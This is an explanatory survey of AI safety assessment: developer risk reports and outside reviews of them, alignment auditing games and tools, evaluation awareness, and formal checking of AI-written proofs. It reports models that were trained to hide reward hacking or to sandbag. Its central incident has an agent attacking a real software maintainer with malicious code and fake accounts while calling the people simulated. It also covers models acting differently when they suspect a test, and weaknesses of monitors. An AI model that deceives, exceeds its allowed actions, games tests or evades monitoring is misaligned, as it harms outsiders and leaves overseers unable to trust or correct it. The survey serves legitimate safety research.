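Public use provides further evidence, because thousands of people try things the testers did not. Months without reports of a dangerous ability make it less likely that the model has one. But this evidence comes after the decision to release the model.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case breaks a claim such as "the risk from this model is very low" into sub-claims that people can check, and gives evidence for each. It should also include rebuttals (ways each sub-claim could be false) and answers to them.

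The main claim of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, for example, was that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine pathways, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data, and a model copying itself out of the company's control. It argued that each pathway added little risk, and supported this with three general claims.

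| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Kind of argument | An objection from METR |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable on highly complex tasks | Inability | Costly scaffolds might make it reliable on longer tasks |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Inability | It might pursue a bad goal without ever writing the goal down |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Trust | It might recognise the tests of its goals |

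METR agreed fully with the claim about unreliability and mostly with the other two, but objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how complicated the harmful actions on some pathways would have to be. Current models might be able to poison training data if nobody took precautions. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in earlier drafts, and the number of "significant" issues fell from six to three.

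The claims also depend on each other. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not have concealed a deceptive motive, partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks. If the claim about unreliability is wrong, the claim about deception is weaker too. If each of three claims has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all three are false is one in a thousand when they are independent, but one in ten when the second and third are false whenever the first is.

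### Which arguments fail first

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the argument has to change as models improve. The company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. If models did significant technical work with little supervision, it would consider such harm "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them. A developer who can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm therefore has to argue that its safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted.

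The argument from inability fails first, because gains in capability directly remove its basis. The 2025 report put the limit of Opus 4's reliability at tens of minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic was calling Opus 4.6 "highly capable, though not fully reliable" on many tasks that take a specialist hours.

Safeguards can fail at any level of capability if nobody notices a fault. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for misuse) that was part of its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by similar events at OpenAI. More capable models may also be better at evading the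 monitors.

An argument from trust doesn't require the model to be weak, so it could in principle outlast the argument from inability. But the evidence for it comes largely from tests of behaviour, and a capable model may recognise when it is being tested. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and thought such recognition might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's goals. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

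Anthropic's August 2026 argument still relies heavily on inability. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and act harmfully without leaving visible signs. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about does little harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely or limited to particular contexts, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic results. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the later claims would fail if the first were false. Because of this kind of uncertainty, it rated the risk "low", although its claims taken at face value implied "very low".

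### The February 2026 argument on automated research

The February report also covered the risk that models could automate research and dangerously speed up AI progress. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". The report's summary described Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields, but the detailed section made only the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

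Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this was not enough. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as those who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

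The survey had other flaws. Employees read in its introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule the higher risk level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their responses, then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also doubted, based on its own trials with programmers, that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

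The argument also had logical flaws that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that if the model could not fully automate AI research, the risk was low. METR pointed out that progress might still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explicitly arguing why.

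METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field in the months since its release. The review showed that a correct conclusion can rest on an inadequate argument, which is hard for readers to discover when only the company examines its case. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance", along with measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

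The review was also late. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### The August 2026 argument

In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* found the company noticeably less confident in this judgment, because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

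The company was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it still considered a true figure above two "plausible." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Estimates this uncertain cannot show that a company is below a limit of two, even if the best guess is slightly lower.

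In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July, the date the report covers, were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After reading METR's separate assessment of research speed and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

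METR had more freedom to publish its November review of automated research than its earlier reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the February review entirely, and it had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which drew only on the company's internal August report. Anthropic redacted neither. For the November review, METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that information had been redacted and whether it mattered to METR's findings.

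METR published the November review 113 days after the date Anthropic's report covered. On METR's latest trend, the length of task that the best models can finish would roughly double in that time.

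## Auditing a model's behaviour when it may know it is being tested

Most of the evidence developers use to argue that a model can be trusted comes from model audits, which are open-ended investigations of one model's behaviour or internals in search of unknown problems. A benchmark measures a problem that someone has already identified, as BBQ does with stereotypes. An auditor may not know whether a model flatters its users, favours one government or plants bugs in code, and has to decide where to look. The auditor also wants to know what the model will do given the chance, which UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

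### Hiding a flaw for auditors to find

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. To learn how much auditors miss, researchers run blind tests, often called auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model and usually also trains the model to deny it. Other people, who don't know what the flaw is, investigate the model for a limited time and report what they think is wrong.

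Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model had a hidden goal of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the grading, and they had trained it to conceal the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. That is encouraging, but the game covered only one flaw in one model, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

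Auditors did much worse in a later game where the other side also tried to provoke false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately scored below their ability on some tests. The other three were benign but could have odd, harmless habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two out of five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the result is no evidence that the auditors could tell the models apart, though five models are too few to estimate a success rate.

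One of Taylor and colleagues' methods, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, did restore the model's full performance. The training sometimes improved the benign models too, so it could not identify which models had been holding back. It can still help an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, if the developer allows the training. Taylor and colleagues caution that deliberately planted flaws may be easier to undo than flaws that arise by themselves.

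The best result comes from a much easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two benign ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

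### AI systems as auditors

Human auditors are scarce, so researchers have also used AI agents as auditors, which can play the same auditing game any number of times. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents. One holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third, an investigator, won an auditing game in only 13% of attempts under standard settings, according to a summary of the same study.

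AuditBench is a much larger version of the game. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as a secret loyalty to one country or a habit of inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each flaw by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It makes ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeds if another model judges that any of them matches the flaw.

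The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the audited model. The best extra tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped less. On average, they helped with only one of the four kinds of model, and they made the investigator perform slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession.

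How the researchers planted the flaw mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a future model would resemble if its flaw arose naturally.

The investigator also failed in some runs where it had the evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries describing this change, but mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator could easily check a guess but had trouble thinking of the right one.

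Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. False alarms matter a lot when serious flaws are rare. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor catches 58% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the sound models. Out of 1,000 models, the auditor would flag 29 flawed ones and 190 sound ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

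AI can also assist human auditors. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had 71 people try to make a model fail, with and without an AI assistant. On average, their attempts succeeded 4.0% of the time without the assistant and 14.2% with it. But 35 people never succeeded with or without it, so the gain came from the other 36. The title of *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) indicates that auditors have also had trouble finding deliberate sabotage in complete records of research projects.

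### An automated audit, step by step

An auditor of a real model has no planted flaw to look for and must try many situations. Anthropic's *Petri*, released as open-source software in October 2025, automates most of this work. It starts from a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of something to explore, such as whether a model would help a manager hide losses from a company's accountants.

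An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes background instructions for the target (the model under audit) and invents tools for it, such as an email account. Then it plays the manager and sends the first message. If the target tries to open an email, the auditor makes one up. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, or write the opening words of the target's reply and let the target continue.

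After the conversation, a judge model scores the transcript on several scales, such as how concerning the target's behaviour was. People then read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds. In its first trial, on 14 frontier models with 111 seeds, Petri brought out deception, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to undermine oversight. Its successor, *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project of Meridian Labs and the AI Security Institute and includes more than 170 seeds.

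This kind of audit can fail at each step. The original seeds mostly describe dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator who had read Petri's results did slightly worse than one who had not (30.9% against 35.5%). The results helped it find models that agree with users' mistakes, but investigators who read them asked the target about a third as many questions, and many used them to follow false leads.

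The auditor model can also affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Automated alignment evaluations have a place*, points out that an auditor might go easy on models from its own family, for example by avoiding their known weaknesses. This is a reason for caution when a company uses one of its models to audit another.

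Judge models raise a similar worry. *Audit tools of the trade* averaged the scores of three judges, which limits how much one unusual judge can skew the result. But three models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't establish that people would agree with them. Two transcripts were also too long for one of the judges to read. Engineers fairly often had to overrule the models that reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, and people can probably agree more easily on whether a programming task is faulty than on whether an answer is deceptive. A person therefore has to read at least the important transcripts before anyone draws a conclusion from the scores.

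### How to tell whether a model recognises a test

Almost everything the target model sees in a Petri audit is invented, and a capable model may notice. This recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. It threatens audits more than it threatens most benchmarks, because a model can behave well just while it is being tested, but knowing about the test isn't enough to solve a hard mathematics problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rate of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its "most aligned" model when it released it in 2025.

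The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. This misses cases where the model notices the test but doesn't write that down. Researchers can also ask the model afterwards what it thinks the task was for, although the question may itself prompt the suspicion. The two methods can give very different results. In one set of simulated tasks from the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). When researchers asked it afterwards, it identified that purpose 45% of the time.

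A newer method translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into readable text. Anthropic published a tool for this in May 2026. According to RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), the translations showed Claude suspecting a test on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but none of this suspicion appeared in its visible reasoning. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. The translations may contain errors, but this low rate shows that the tool doesn't find suspicion everywhere.

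The kind of test the model thinks it is in also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) separated cases where Qwen3-32B thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it thought someone was testing its limits. The model complied with requests more often in the first group, by at least 24 percentage points. An evaluator who suppresses every kind of awareness at once may therefore move the result in either direction.

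### The same task from a different user

A model that recognises a test may still act as it otherwise would. To find out whether recognition changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary the clue that suggests a test and keep the task the same. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, did this by varying the user's identity. It ran mainly in Claude Code, a programming tool that gives the model the user's email address.

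The researchers created 280 user profiles in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They paired each profile with the same questions, about 100 per task. Claude had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, mark an answer out of 10, and respond to requests near the line between harmless and harmful.

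The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, rated its chance of solving the problems 1.5 percentage points lower and marked answers 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned more often before replying. Unknown employees of the same organisations had a weaker effect in the same direction, while celebrities hardly changed Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said.

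Claude was more cautious about itself with people from AI organisations, but it refused their borderline requests about as often as anyone else's. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. With Emily Bender, another well-known name in the group, suspicion rose by 14 points.

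Reading Claude's reasoning would not have revealed this. Claude mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%, though the researchers could see only summaries of its reasoning. Most of the fall in confidence remained when reasoning was switched off.

They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. When the user was Askell, 22 of the models expressed lower confidence, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned who the user was, in 64% of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, but they still behaved differently with her. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

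The averages probably overstate how much identity matters in general, because Zhong and colleagues chose tasks and Claude models that had shown an effect in a pilot. They found no effect in another pilot task, where Claude judged whether transcripts contained reward hacking. The study is better evidence that such effects exist and can be invisible in the reasoning than of how large they usually are. Audits that use invented names and companies may therefore miss behaviour that appears only with particular people.

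AuditBench includes a model deliberately built to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour. The investigator did far better with a tool that has the model write the user's side of the conversation, succeeding in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. The tool helped because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

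### The July 2026 incident

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. On 28 July 2026, during a cyber test, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and the institute contained the problem within about an hour, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had spoiled METR's measurement a month earlier.

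In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The project did not accept the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the agents to stay off the internet, and it accepted that its choices had to some degree made the behaviour possible.

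The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, but the institute also wanted to know why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

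During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it honestly believed this, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run offline. In a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the last summary before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on, with another model inventing the results of its actions, or stopped and asked it about the maintainer.

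After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%).

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although people who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which allowed the model to continue. They suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but they had no access to the training details and call their evidence for this indirect.

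Other models behaved similarly in the replays. Of the seven whose results the researchers could interpret, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The rest often did, even though they acknowledged the harm when asked. The researchers then wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the problem was, and used Petri to run eight models through them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
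|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

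Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which almost never attacked in the new scenarios, often continued the attack in the replays. One likely reason is that a replay starts with the plan already under way, whereas in a new scenario the model has to come up with it. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% is only limited reassurance, because a model that stops only when it meets an obstacle may go further once it is capable enough to get past it. The rate rose over three successive OpenAI models, from 0% to 7% to 32%.

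The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Their alignment may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising when to behave well. The institute says it can't confidently attribute their better behaviour to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about how much of the change is due to training rather than awareness. Settling the disagreement would require a test that the new models do not recognise.

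The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, and it might be more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still count its attacks as misconduct, because its instructions did not permit them. They advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5's output wrongly described real people as simulated.

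### Ways around evaluation awareness

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic added a classifier that watches for implausible behaviour by the auditor, and rewrote the seed instructions. It expected these changes to reduce unspoken awareness of being tested as well, but had no firm evidence of how much. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. The average score on a measure of how hard it is to distinguish an audit from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of cheating did not change significantly. Awareness may not have affected the earlier results much, or the audits may still have been too unrealistic for a difference to appear.

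The obvious way to go further is to connect the model to real systems, as the institute did in July. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes the tests safer but easier to recognise. Some methods also rely on altering the record of a conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that these methods could become invalid if a model can tell that someone has inserted or edited its earlier replies.

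Auditors can also examine a sample of real use, where models seem to suspect a test far less often. But by then any harm has already happened, and a search can miss it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review of tests with unintended internet access missed one of four break-ins because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

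Even a complete search finds misconduct only if the reviewer can recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident at Anthropic involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A reviewer who trusts the stated reasons will miss cases in which the model has rationalised its misconduct.

Examining a model's internals can reveal suspicion that it is being tested which its written reasoning leaves out, as with the 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified. This requires deep access to the model, which outside bodies seldom have. The results are also hard to trust. In the sandbagging game, a method that looked for signs of deception in the activations correctly identified one of the sandbaggers but also flagged benign models.

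Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues in which these oracles performed significantly worse without a safe model to build them from. An auditor may have no safe version of the model under suspicion. An oracle might instead be built from a snapshot saved before the flaw developed, but the experiment left open whether it could still interpret the finished model's activations.

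## Checking results that AI systems themselves produce

Mathematics is the easiest place to check what AI systems produce, because a program can check every step of a proof. Readers don't have to trust the model or understand how it works. A model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test, but this can't make an incorrect proof correct.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, dates from 2013 and is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses it mainly for its library, Mathlib, because new proofs can build on the large body of mathematics already verified there.

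In Lean, for example, the statement that the square of an odd number is odd means that for every natural number n, if there is a k with n = 2k + 1, then there is an m with n² = 2m + 1. The proof has to supply m, and m = 2k² + 2k works because (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Lean breaks that equation down into basic rules of arithmetic and checks each one. If the author had supplied 2k² + k, the two sides would differ by 2k and Lean would reject the proof.

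Authors rarely write out the basic steps of a proof. Other parts of Lean, or an AI system, can search for them, but a small program called the kernel always checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. A bug in the search can waste time but can't make a false statement pass. The kernel itself must be correct, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a "soundness bug", the kind of fault that could let a false statement through. One protection, which Lean's creator describes in de Moura (2026), *Lean*, is to export a proof and check it independently.

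An author can also leave a gap in a proof. The word "sorry" makes Lean provisionally accept a step without a proof, and an extra axiom adds an assumption that nobody has to prove. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, one "sorry" lets Lean accept everything built on it. Such gaps are easy to search for, and the main files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no "sorry" and no added axioms.

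It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version, so someone trying to prove it would probably discover the mistake. But Lean would accept a disproof immediately, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem was false.

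Other mistakes make a hard statement easy to prove. The twin prime conjecture says that for any number N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Someone might instead write that there is a p larger than N such that, *if* p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Any p larger than N that isn't prime satisfies this, because the condition doesn't apply to it. Lean would accept a proof of this version a few lines long, even if the file were titled "Twin prime conjecture".

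A similar problem arises when a question asks for an answer as well as a proof. If the task is to find all numbers with a certain property, a model can answer "the set of all numbers with that property" and prove that this is correct. Axiom's *verify proof*, the documentation for a checking tool, warns that the tool does not check for such answers and suggests that what counts as a proper solution may be a philosophical question that Lean can't settle.

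### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to Xena, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI's own count was 300 main results, or about 42%, according to The Verge, as cited in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

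OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code, which fits the idea that formal proofs are safer, but one error is weak evidence. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other manuscripts needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

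Other manuscripts also depend on each other. The model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long and uses two other new results from the same release. A referee would have to check those results too to verify the whole proof.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't formally prove its main result. Of the 290 theorems that Xena counted as having code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that this code did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

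Even when the code does state the main theorem, someone still has to read the statement, and how much work that takes has little to do with the length of the proof. The release's best-known result is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the central function, so an expert can read it quickly. By contrast, one proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib for the statement alone.

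A statement can also be too long for anyone to have checked it properly. In November the company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. According to Xena, whose author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already accept, because a slip in the definitions would probably make the statement false and so impossible to prove.

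The argument is weaker for new results, since nobody knows in advance whether the statement should be provable. It is weakest for counterexamples, which make up 78 of the 372 results. A mistake in a definition can create a counterexample that has nothing to do with the original question, as happens when a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fails to exclude zeros.

Human checking has been slow. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By 12 November, Xena could report how many files left out the main theorem, but many of the papers had not been through all its recommended tests. Its author had no reason to expect failures and said nothing was stopping people from doing the work.

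A formal proof can be so long that a reviewer's computer can't check it. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Manuscripts without Lean code need human referees, and some are very hard to read. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition, more formal proofs, and funding for workshops on understanding major results.

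AI systems are also making it much easier to produce formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta presenting formal versions of 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts judged the work sound. By 9 November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Axiom reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that it used for the classification of finite simple groups. Taylor has published instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers.

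This is the best evidence so far for the strong form of the claim that checking keeps pace, because the same advance that lets models find proofs also lets them write proofs that a computer can check. But people still have to read the statements, and more formal proofs mean more statements to read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts support formalising mathematics but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Large libraries of unread definitions are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

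In December, the checked theorem again covered only part of the wider result. OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's finer, "smooth" structure. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The manuscripts also contain an argument that there are infinitely many counterexamples, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out.

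### What a correct proof means in practice

Lean also can't determine whether a correct theorem matters. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to have practical value once mathematicians understood the new ideas. In cryptography, a new theorem can matter immediately, because banks and governments rely on certain problems being hard to solve.

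On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers expect it to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that computers had checked the proofs in Lean.

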